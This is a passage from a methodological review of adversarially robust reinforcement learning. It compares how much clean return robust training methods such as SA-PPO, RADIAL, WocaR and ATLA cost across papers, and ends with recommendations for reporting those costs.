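If HalfCheetah and Walker2d had similar penalties at equal budgets, and both penalties grew with the budget, HalfCheetah's larger losses would come mainly from its larger budget. If HalfCheetah lost more at every budget, the difference would come from the environment. The penalty might also grow faster with the budget in one environment than in another, and then no single number could describe the effect of either the budget or the environment.

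A second version could match the budgets by how much an attack reduces return. For each robot, researchers would find the budget at which a fixed attack halves the standard agent's return, then train at that budget. Any remaining differences in the penalty would be harder to attribute to one robot facing a more damaging adversary.

Researchers who have already trained agents at the usual budgets could start by adding two combinations, HalfCheetah at 0.05 and Walker2d at 0.15. Comparing these with the existing results would show whether the larger penalty depends on the robot or the budget.

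## Why the same method shows different penalties in different papers

Published penalties can differ even when the method, robot and perturbation budget are the same. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 0.15, SA-PPO, which penalises changes in the action, lost 49 percent of its clean return in one paper, 25 percent in another and 5 percent in a third.

The table compares SA-PPO and RADIAL across three papers: Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper introducing ATLA, Oikarinen and colleagues' RADIAL paper, and a later re-run of both methods by Li and colleagues. Each cell gives the clean return of the paper's own standard PPO agent, then that of the robust agent, with the penalty in brackets.

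| Method and task | ATLA paper | RADIAL paper | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, Hopper | 3,167 → 3,705 (−17%) | 2,741 → 3,585 (−31%) | 3,081 → 3,518 (−14%) |
| SA-PPO, Walker2d | 4,472 → 4,487 (0%) | 3,635 → 3,776 (−4%) | 4,662 → 4,875 (−5%) |
| SA-PPO, HalfCheetah | 7,117 → 3,632 (49%) | 5,566 → 4,175 (25%) | 5,048 → 4,780 (5%) |
| SA-PPO, Ant | 5,687 → 4,292 (25%) | – | 5,381 → 5,367 (0%) |
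| RADIAL, Hopper | – | 2,741 → 3,738 (−36%) | 3,081 → 3,254 (−6%) |
| RADIAL, Walker2d | – | 3,635 → 5,252 (−44%) | 4,662 → 2,531 (46%) |
| RADIAL, HalfCheetah | – | 5,566 → 4,724 (15%) | 5,048 → 4,739 (6%) |

The papers differ more in the size of the effect than in its direction. In all three papers, SA-PPO gained on Hopper, gained or stayed level on Walker2d, and lost on HalfCheetah. The clear exception is RADIAL on Walker2d, which gained 44 percent in its own paper and lost 46 percent in the re-run.

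### A re-run of three methods under one set-up

Li and colleagues retrained SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR with the official code to compare them with their own method, BARPO. They trained 17 agents per method, all with the same feedforward network. They tested every agent with four of their six attacks and picked the median agent based on both clean and attacked returns. They ran the other two attacks only on that agent, because those attacks require training an adversary and need much more computation.

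The table shows the clean returns of the median agents. Numbers after ± are standard deviations over 50 episodes of that one agent.

| Task | Standard PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 ± 638 | 3,518 ± 272 | 3,254 ± 714 | 3,629 ± 35 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 ± 22 | 4,875 ± 278 | 2,531 ± 1,089 | 4,226 ± 938 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 ± 526 | 4,780 ± 1,456 | 4,739 ± 80 | 4,723 ± 462 |
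| Ant | 5,381 ± 1,308 | 5,367 ± 94 | 4,358 ± 98 | 4,069 ± 598 |

In the re-run, WocaR gained 18 percent in clean return on Hopper but lost 9 percent on Walker2d, 6 percent on HalfCheetah and 24 percent on Ant. Its original paper had reported a loss of only 2 percent on Ant. SA-PPO's penalty on Ant fell from 25 percent in the ATLA paper to zero in the re-run. Someone choosing between the two methods for clean return on Ant would therefore pick WocaR based on the earlier papers but SA-PPO based on the re-run.

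The re-run was meant to show that BARPO was better, so it isn't a neutral benchmark. But that aim can't explain why SA-PPO did so much better on HalfCheetah and Ant in the re-run than in the ATLA paper, where largely the same people who had invented SA-PPO used it as a comparison for their newer method.

Li and colleagues found almost the same gain from SA-PPO on Humanoid as the original SA-PPO paper. Their standard agent earned 5,227 points and their SA-PPO agent 6,315, a gain of 21 percent. The original paper reported gains of 21 and 26 percent for its two solvers, over a standard agent that earned 5,271 points. The two versions of the task may differ slightly, since Li and colleagues' robot has 348 inputs instead of 376. Still, a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation when two groups found such similar gains over almost equally strong standard agents.

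### The strength of the standard agent

Standard PPO, which includes no robust training, scored 7,117 points on HalfCheetah in the ATLA paper, 5,566 in the RADIAL paper and 5,048 in the re-run. The lowest score is 29 percent below the highest, a larger gap than most of the penalties in the first table.

The ATLA paper's SA-PPO agent scored 3,632 points, which is a penalty of 28 percent against the re-run's standard agent, instead of 49 percent against the paper's own. The re-run's weaker standard agent thus accounts for 21 of the 44 percentage points between the two papers, and the better SA-PPO agent for the other 23. Swapping the SA-PPO agents first raises the standard agent's share to 28 points. Either way, about half of the disagreement or more comes from agents that had no robust training.

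The baseline matters less for RADIAL on Walker2d. The original RADIAL agent would still show a 13 percent gain if compared with the re-run's standard agent. Most of the 90-point swing comes from the difference between the two RADIAL agents, one of which earned more than twice as much reward as the other.

In a smaller example, two papers probably report results for the same robust agent. The ATLA paper and the original SA-PPO paper both list an SA-PPO agent on Walker2d with 4,487 points and a standard deviation of 61. The standard agent earned 4,620 points in the SA-PPO paper and 4,472 in the ATLA paper, so the robust agent has a penalty of 3 percent in the first and no penalty in the second.

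On Hopper, the best of the three standard agents scored 16 percent higher than the worst, while the SA-PPO agents were within 5 percent of each other. SA-PPO's gain looks largest in the RADIAL paper mainly because the standard agent there was the weakest.

The high HalfCheetah score in the ATLA paper is probably partly due to tuning. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best learning rates and entropy bonus (a reward for varied actions) for standard PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant. One could test this directly by training standard PPO and SA-PPO in Li and colleagues' code with the ATLA paper's HalfCheetah settings. If the standard agent then earned about 7,000 points and SA-PPO stayed below 5,000, a poorly tuned baseline would mostly explain why the penalty in the re-run was only 5 percent.

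### Feedforward and recurrent networks

When a robust agent has a recurrent network, its penalty depends on whether the standard agent it is compared with has one too. Zhang and colleagues trained standard PPO agents with and without recurrent networks, so readers can calculate recurrent ATLA's penalty against either.

| Task | Standard PPO, feedforward | Standard PPO, recurrent | ATLA, recurrent | Penalty against recurrent PPO | Penalty against feedforward PPO |
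|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 3,060 | 3,487 | −14% | −10% |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,785 | 3,920 | −41% | 12% |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,696 | 5,612 | 1% | 1% |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,609 | 5,766 | −3% | 19% |

On Walker2d, ATLA's clean return was 41 percent higher than recurrent PPO's but 12 percent lower than feedforward PPO's. Using a recurrent network in standard PPO, without any adversary, lowered its return by 38 percent on Walker2d and 21 percent on HalfCheetah.

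Comparing agents with the same kind of network isolates the effect of the adversary, while comparing ATLA with the best available standard agent shows how much clean return a user would give up by choosing ATLA. But the recurrent comparison is fair only if both agents were equally well tuned. Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller search for settings for recurrent PPO, staying close to the values that suited the feedforward agent. Recurrent PPO's low score on Walker2d, with a standard deviation of 1,121 points between episodes, suggests that this search may have missed better settings. If so, part of ATLA's 41 percent gain comes from a weak baseline.

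ATLA with an added SA term also shows either a gain or a penalty depending on the baseline. On HalfCheetah, it scored 6,157 points, 10 percent more than recurrent PPO but 13 percent less than feedforward PPO.

The kind of network may also help explain WocaR's larger loss on Ant in the re-run, since the original WocaR agents were recurrent and Li and colleagues' were feedforward. Training WocaR with both kinds of network under otherwise equal conditions would test this.

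### Training length and budget

The same method can show a loss in clean return at one training length and a gain at another. Zhang and colleagues measured the clean return of the recurrent ATLA agent with the SA term at five points during training. Percentages in brackets are penalties relative to the finished recurrent PPO agent.

| Share of training completed | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
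|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,440 (−12%) | 989 (64%) | 2,634 (54%) | 4,525 (19%) |
| 40% | 1,161 (62%) | 3,506 (−26%) | 4,532 (20%) | 5,567 (1%) |
| 60% | 3,013 (2%) | 2,203 (21%) | 5,007 (12%) | 5,955 (−6%) |
| 80% | 3,569 (−17%) | 3,803 (−37%) | 5,127 (10%) | 5,956 (−6%) |
| 100% | 3,291 (−8%) | 3,842 (−38%) | 5,393 (5%) | 6,300 (−12%) |

On HalfCheetah, the ATLA agent trained for 5 million steps and recurrent PPO for 2 million. After 2 million steps, or 40 percent of its training, the ATLA agent was 1 percent behind recurrent PPO, and by the end it was 12 percent ahead. If the 5 million steps include those used to train the adversary, the fairer comparison is at 80 percent of training, when the agent itself had trained for about 2 million steps and was 6 percent ahead.

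On Hopper, the agent's clean return went from a 12 percent gain at the first measurement to a 62 percent loss at the second and roughly no penalty at the third. If training had stopped 40 percent of the way through, a paper would have reported a severe penalty for a method that ends with a gain. Since each column appears to follow a single agent, another run might show the drop at a different time or not at all.

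Differences between papers are harder to attribute to training length. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their HalfCheetah agents for about 4.1 million steps, twice as long as the ATLA paper trained its standard agent, but their standard agent earned 22 percent less reward. Other differences between the papers evidently outweighed any benefit of longer training.

A shorter training run doesn't explain RADIAL's failure on Walker2d in the re-run either. Li and colleagues trained RADIAL for 4 million steps on this robot, almost as long as in the original paper, and gave SA-PPO and WocaR only 2 million. A larger perturbation budget doesn't explain the failure, because Li and colleagues list a budget of 0.05, while the original RADIAL agent trained at 0.075 and gained clean return.

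The schedule for reaching the full budget is another possible cause. Li and colleagues raised the budget from zero over the first 732 iterations of 2,048 steps each. SA-PPO and WocaR trained for 976 iterations, so they spent the last quarter of training at the full budget. RADIAL trained for 2,000 iterations. If it followed the same schedule, it spent 63 percent of its training at the full budget, which could have made learning to walk harder. However, RADIAL didn't fail in the same way on Hopper or HalfCheetah.

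### Tuning the robustness weight

Robust methods have at least one setting that standard PPO lacks, and authors usually choose its value for robustness. In SA-PPO, one such setting is κ, and a larger κ puts more weight on robustness. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.000001 to 1, training 21 agents with each. They kept the value whose median agent had the highest return under its worst attack, without considering clean return.

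Tuning κ, the weight on SA-PPO's robustness term, doesn't always favour the robust agent in a clean comparison. SA-PPO kept the learning rates that suited standard PPO, and a different rate might have worked better with the robustness term. Tuning can also lower clean return if a larger κ is chosen because it gives better protection. On Hopper, SA-PPO earned 17 percent more clean return than standard PPO with the chosen κ of 0.03, but with κ at 1 it earned 1,436 points, a penalty of 55 percent.

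Li and colleagues measured the effect of κ in BARPO, where larger values again put more weight on robustness. The percentages are penalties relative to their standard PPO agent.

| Task | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,151 (30%) | 3,684 (−20%) | 3,636 (−18%) |
| Walker2d | 4,672 (0%) | 4,732 (−2%) | 4,401 (6%) |
| HalfCheetah | 5,133 (−2%) | 4,837 (4%) | 3,843 (24%) |
| Ant | 5,596 (−4%) | 5,557 (−3%) | 5,024 (7%) |

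The main BARPO results use κ = 1 on Ant and κ = 0.3 on the other robots. With κ = 0.3 on Ant as well, BARPO would have gained 3 percent in clean return instead of losing 7 percent, but its worst return under attack would have been 1,413 points instead of 2,825. On HalfCheetah, raising κ from 0.1 to 1 increased the worst return under attack from 749 to 3,436 points but turned a small gain in clean return into a 24 percent penalty. Two groups could therefore run the same code on HalfCheetah and report penalties more than 20 percentage points apart because they chose κ for different amounts of protection.

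Something like this may have happened with SA-PPO on that robot. A learned adversary reduced the ATLA paper's agent from 3,632 points to 3,028, and the re-run's agent from 4,780 to 1,443. The ATLA paper's agent had a larger clean-return penalty and was much more robust, as one would expect if its defence was stronger.

Ant doesn't fit this explanation. The re-run's SA-PPO agent scored higher on this robot both with clean observations (5,367 points versus 4,292) and against a learned adversary (4,227 versus 2,511). Li and colleagues also used a larger κ here. They tried five values from 0.01 to 1 and kept the one that made the agent most robust, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 0.003.

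The same regularization weight κ can have different effects in different implementations. Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation, which makes the regularization term larger than a gradient search does, so the same κ constrains the policy more. Li and colleagues mention both techniques for SA-PPO but report only one result per robot. A reader therefore can't tell from κ alone which group trained the stronger defence.

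### Which trained agent a paper reports

A group that trains many agents has to choose which one's score to report. Zhang and colleagues reported the one with the median robustness among 21 agents, and its clean return may not be typical.

Suppose that clean returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the standard agent's average return, and are unrelated to robustness. Choosing the agent with median robustness then amounts to choosing a clean return at random. If the group compares one such agent from each method, the penalty has a standard error of 10 × √2, or about 14 percentage points, no matter how many agents the group trained. If the group took the median of all 21 clean returns for each method, the standard error would be about 4 points.

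The problem is smaller if clean and attacked returns are closely related. For example, if agents that resist attacks better always have lower clean returns, the agent with median robustness also has the median clean return. But such a close relationship is unlikely for standard PPO. Almost all of its agents do badly under a strong attack, so their robustness ranking may depend on how they happen to fail rather than on how well they walk.

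Li and colleagues' rule is better suited to measuring the penalty because it also takes clean return into account. They don't specify how much weight each return gets, so their median agent could still be above or below the median on clean return alone. The rule also makes RADIAL's poor result on Walker2d harder to dismiss as one bad run, since the reported agent was the median of 17. The original RADIAL agent may have been unusually good, or the two groups' settings may have differed in a way that matters on this robot.

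Research groups that select an agent by robustness could also report a typical clean return with little extra computation. They have already trained all the agents, and running 50 clean episodes per agent takes far less computation than training hundreds of adversaries. Reporting the median and spread of those clean returns would let readers distinguish a method's usual penalty from the selected agent's.

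### How many runs a difference needs

A common standard for planning experiments is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level. For a comparison of two averages, the required number of runs per method is roughly

n = 15.7 × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect, both as percentages of the standard agent's return. With very few runs, the required number is slightly higher, and the figures below include this correction.

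The three papers don't report σ for their clean returns. Across the papers, the standard agents' scores have a standard deviation of about 8 percent on Hopper, 13 percent on Walker2d and 18 percent on HalfCheetah. These are crude estimates from three scores each, and they partly reflect differences in settings, but they suggest that 10 to 20 percent is a reasonable range to plan for.

If σ is 10 percent, detecting a 20 percent penalty takes about 6 runs per method, and detecting a 5 percent penalty takes 64. If σ is 20 percent, the numbers rise to 17 and 252. The 100 runs that *Position* recommends would therefore be enough to detect a 5 percent penalty if σ is 10 percent, but not if it is 20 percent.

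With 17 runs per method, as in the re-run, an experiment can reliably detect a difference about as large as σ. RADIAL's 46 percent loss on Walker2d and WocaR's 24 percent loss on Ant are above that threshold for the whole range of σ, provided the median agents' returns are close to the average returns. SA-PPO's 5 percent loss on HalfCheetah is below it even if σ is only 10 percent.

More runs would only make each group's estimate of its penalty more precise. If the ATLA paper and the re-run used different learning rates on HalfCheetah, then even after hundreds of runs, one standard agent would average about 7,000 points and the other about 5,000, and the two penalties would still differ.

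## How often papers leave the penalty out

Calculating a clean-return penalty requires the clean returns of both the standard agent and the robust agent, measured under the same conditions. Some papers report only one of these returns, and some report neither. A brief search of a preprint archive found no published count of how often papers omit them. The search didn't cover the full text of surveys, so a survey may include one.

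### A count of 24 papers

The table below sorts 24 papers by how they report clean return. Of these, 22 are the studies of adversarially trained agents whose results earlier sections describe. The other two appear here for the first time. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) introduces a training method called Advis, and *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tests existing methods on Atari games. The table leaves out papers cited only for an argument or only through results in another group's tables. The sorting is based on each paper's main results, so a number in an appendix could move a paper to another row.

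| Clean return in the paper | Observation adversaries | Action or dynamics adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for both agents | 9 (SA, ATLA, RADIAL, WocaR, BARPO, CAR-DQN, S-DQN, BCL, and the safe-driving study by Liu, Guo and colleagues) | 1 (RARL) |
| Only in a figure | 2 (Pattanaik and colleagues, Schott and colleagues) | 3 (Tessler and colleagues, A2P, Pan and colleagues) |
| Numbers for the robust agent only | 1 (Advis) | 0 |
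| None | 3 (IGCARL, CARRL, Korkmaz) | 5 (RAP, RRLS, M2TD3, *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Ma and colleagues) |

Readers can calculate a penalty from printed numbers in 9 of the 15 papers on observation adversaries, but in only 1 of the 9 on action or dynamics adversaries. These figures aren't an estimate for the field. The sample probably makes reporting look better than it is, because many of the papers were chosen for having clean returns to discuss. Some pairs of papers, such as SA and ATLA or IGCARL and CARRL, also come from largely the same group.

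Some papers in the last row report other useful results. The IGCARL and CARRL papers give clean success rates, collision rates and speeds, and several dynamics papers give averages over a range of physics settings.

Habit may partly explain the difference between the two columns. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues listed "natural" returns next to the returns under each attack. Later papers on observation attacks use much the same layout, but papers on changed physics have no such convention.

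### When the standard agent is missing

Advis estimates an agent's return under attack without attacking it. For each recorded action, it calculates how likely the agent would have been to take that action if an adversary had shifted the observation in the most harmful way. It divides this probability by the action's original probability, multiplies the ratios over successive steps, and weights the recorded return by the product. If an attack would have halved the probability of a good action at each of three steps, the weight is 1/8. Training then raises the estimated return or reduces its distance from the clean return.

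Andam and colleagues compare Advis with five earlier methods on three robots. Advis had the highest return under the worst attack on all three, but its clean return was well below that of the best other robust agent. Their results table has no standard PPO agent, so the penalty can't be calculated from it. The last two columns of the next table show the result of borrowing a baseline from the ATLA paper, the RADIAL paper or the re-run by Li and colleagues.

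| Task | Advis, clean return | Best other robust agent, clean return | Standard PPO in the three other papers | Penalty with a borrowed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,600 | 3,555 (SA) | 2,741 to 3,167 | 5% to 18% |
| Walker2d | 4,627 | 6,403 (WocaR) | 3,635 to 4,662 | −27% to 1% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 | 5,666 (WocaR) | 5,048 to 7,117 | 5% to 33% |

The borrowed baselines are particularly misleading on Walker2d. Three of the other robust agents in the Advis paper earned more than 6,000 points there, far more than any of the borrowed standard agents did. Andam and colleagues used their own code and a newer version of the simulated robots, which may explain the higher scores. If standard PPO also earned about 6,400 points in this setup, Advis would have a penalty of 28 percent instead of none.

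They also average differently, reporting the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. Suppose a robot earns 4,000 points in 80 percent of episodes but falls early in the others and earns 500. Its ordinary mean is 3,300 points, but its interquartile mean is 4,000, as if it never fell. A reader who compares this figure with an ordinary mean from another paper would underestimate the penalty.

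Andam and colleagues also filtered the agents whose clean returns they report. When choosing settings for each method, they discarded agents with poor clean performance before testing the rest under attack. This is sensible for someone who wants a usable agent, but it means the table can't show how often a method produces agents with a large penalty.

Adding the missing row for standard PPO would take little computation. The paper already reports standard PPO's training time on HalfCheetah, which was about half of SA's. Testing the six robust methods against learned adversaries took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot, so running one more agent for a thousand clean episodes would add very little.

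### Scores that divide by the agent's own clean return

Even a paper that measures both agents can hide the penalty in its summary score. The robustness score R used by Li and colleagues is the change in return under attack as a share of the agent's own clean return. On Ant, their max-min agent, ARPO, scores an almost perfect −0.034 despite its 68 percent clean-return penalty. (The returns they print give −0.036, a trivial difference.)

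The score leaves out the penalty P by design. If returns are measured from zero, the agent's attacked return as a share of the standard agent's clean return is

(1 − P) × (1 + R)

On Ant, the ARPO agent earns 32 percent of the standard agent's return when neither is attacked. Under attack, it keeps 96 percent of its own return, which is about 31 percent (0.32 × 0.96) of what the standard agent earns without an attack.

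The score can also rank two robust agents in the wrong order. The next table compares ARPO with BARPO, a version of ARPO with a weaker training adversary and a clean term.

| Task | Robustness score, ARPO | Robustness score, BARPO | Worst attacked return, ARPO | Worst attacked return, BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −0.524 | −0.636 | 1,001 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | −0.394 | −0.436 | 1,270 | 2,699 |
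| HalfCheetah | −0.236 | −0.342 | 1,079 | 3,181 |
| Ant | −0.034 | −0.438 | 1,648 | 2,825 |

ARPO has the better robustness score on every robot, but BARPO earns more under the worst attack on every robot and also earns more without an attack. A user would therefore have no reason to prefer ARPO. Li and colleagues report the clean returns beside the scores, which lets readers see that ARPO's are lower. Someone who quoted only the scores would rank the two methods wrongly.

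Korkmaz uses a similar measure for Atari agents, called impact:

I = (clean score − disturbed score) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

Impact also measures an agent's loss relative to its own original score. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means that the agent's score falls to the lowest the game allows. If the lowest possible score is zero, a drop from 1,000 points to 500 and a drop from 500 to 250 both have an impact of 0.5.

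Korkmaz tested standard agents and agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL under simple changes to the image, and concluded that the standard agents were more robust. The changes, which didn't depend on the agent, included altered brightness and contrast, blurring, small rotations or shifts, changes of perspective, and compression artefacts.

The reported impacts are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. They cover six kinds of change in each of two games, BankHeist and Pong, so each robust agent can be compared with the standard agent 12 times. SA-DQN lost a smaller share of its score than the standard agent in five comparisons, a larger share in four and the same share in three. RADIAL lost a smaller share in three, a larger share in seven and the same share in two. Most of the differences are tiny because nearly every agent's score collapsed. The largest difference favours robust training.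 Blurring the image in BankHeist reduced SA-DQN's score by 0.3 percent and the standard agent's by 98 percent.

The conclusion rests mainly on a figure that shows results at different strengths of each change. In one example, a range of brightness shifts made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but had almost no effect on the standard agent. This is evidence that training against small pixel changes can leave an agent more fragile to other changes, but it doesn't show the clean-return penalty.

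Korkmaz reports no clean scores for any agent. Readers can sometimes calculate them for the standard agents, because the paper gives both their disturbed scores and their impacts. In TimePilot, one attack left a score of 4,090 with an impact of 0.567. If the lowest possible score is zero, the clean score was 4,090 / (1 − 0.567), or about 9,450. Five of the other six disturbances give almost the same answer. The paper gives only impacts for the adversarially trained agents, so their clean scores can't be recovered.

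The unreported penalties may be small in this case. In other papers, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN lost no clean return in Pong and at most 6 percent in BankHeist. But a reader of this paper alone can't tell whether its agents did as well.

Dividing every agent's result by the same standard agent's clean return keeps the penalty visible. Mohan and colleagues appear to do this when they test defences that filter an agent's observations after training. On their simulated road, attacks hardly affected an undefended SAC agent, which still scored about 1.00. Adding a detector for suspicious observations lowered the score to between 0.15 and 0.17. Nearly all of that loss must come from the defence, and dividing by the defended agent's own clean return could have hidden it.

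A shared baseline has to be a competent agent, though. In a moon-landing task where the PPO agent had learned little, a defence that clips unusual observations scored below −16, and attacks seemed to improve the undefended agent by 28 to 47 percent.

### A repeated row in a results table

A paper can report clean returns for both agents and still give the wrong penalty. The main DDPG table in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues repeats the standard agents' clean returns as those of agents attacked on half their training steps, so this training appears to have no penalty.

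The appendix gives different clean returns for the same agents on every task except InvertedPendulum, where all agents have the maximum score. The Reacher penalties use the earlier floor of −28.

| Task | Standard agent | Half of steps attacked, main table | Half of steps attacked, appendix | Penalty from the appendix | Penalty with all steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,302 | 3,302 | 2,694 | 18% | 71% |
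| Walker2d | 1,870 | 1,870 | 1,818 | 3% | 75% |
| Ant | 1,487 | 1,487 | 1,522 | −2% | 27% |
| Reacher | −4.37 | −4.37 | −5.20 | 4% | 6% |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

The appendix is probably right. The attacked returns in the main table match the lowest attacked returns in the appendix on all five tasks, so someone most likely copied the standard agent's clean row into the wrong place. Anyone who cites these numbers should check whether the published conference version has the same error.

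In the corrected values, most of the penalty on the three walking robots comes from raising the share of attacked steps from half to all. When half are attacked, only Hopper has a clear penalty, with a 95 percent interval of 11 to 26 percent based on 50 episodes per agent. This suggests that DDPG can tolerate a good deal of false experience as long as it also gets some clean experience. The exact relationship remains unknown because there are only three settings, with one reported agent for each.

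### What a paper would have to print

Two clean returns are enough to calculate a penalty, but the result can be meaningless if the standard agent was poorly tuned. When Zhang and colleagues first trained standard PPO on Humanoid with another group's published settings, it scored only about 2,000 points. They raised the score to about 5,000 by searching for better learning rates. SA-PPO scored well with either set of learning rates, so without the search they could have reported that it increased clean return by more than 200 percent instead of 26 percent.

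The spread between training runs also matters, but papers often show it without giving numbers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, show the spread of their agents' clean returns only in box plots.

Hidden differences in code can also mean that two papers test different methods under the same name. Andam and colleagues report that the published SA code contains an error in its gradient search for the worst observation, and that later projects inherited the error. They also found that the WocaR code omits the extra weight on critical states that its paper describes.

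The first three items below are the minimum for calculating a penalty, and the other three let readers judge how far to trust it:

1. The clean returns of the standard agent and the robust agent, as numbers in the task's own units, from the same version of the environment and with the same kind of average.
2. A reference score, such as the return of a random policy, for any task where returns can be negative or where a useless policy scores far from zero.
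3. For methods that vary the physics, the default value of each parameter and both agents' returns at those values.
4. The number of training runs and test episodes, the standard deviation of clean return between runs, and the rule for choosing any single agent whose score the paper reports.
5. The number of training steps, the type of network and the range of settings tried for each agent, including the standard one.
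6. The training budget, the robustness weight and its direction, and the version of the code.
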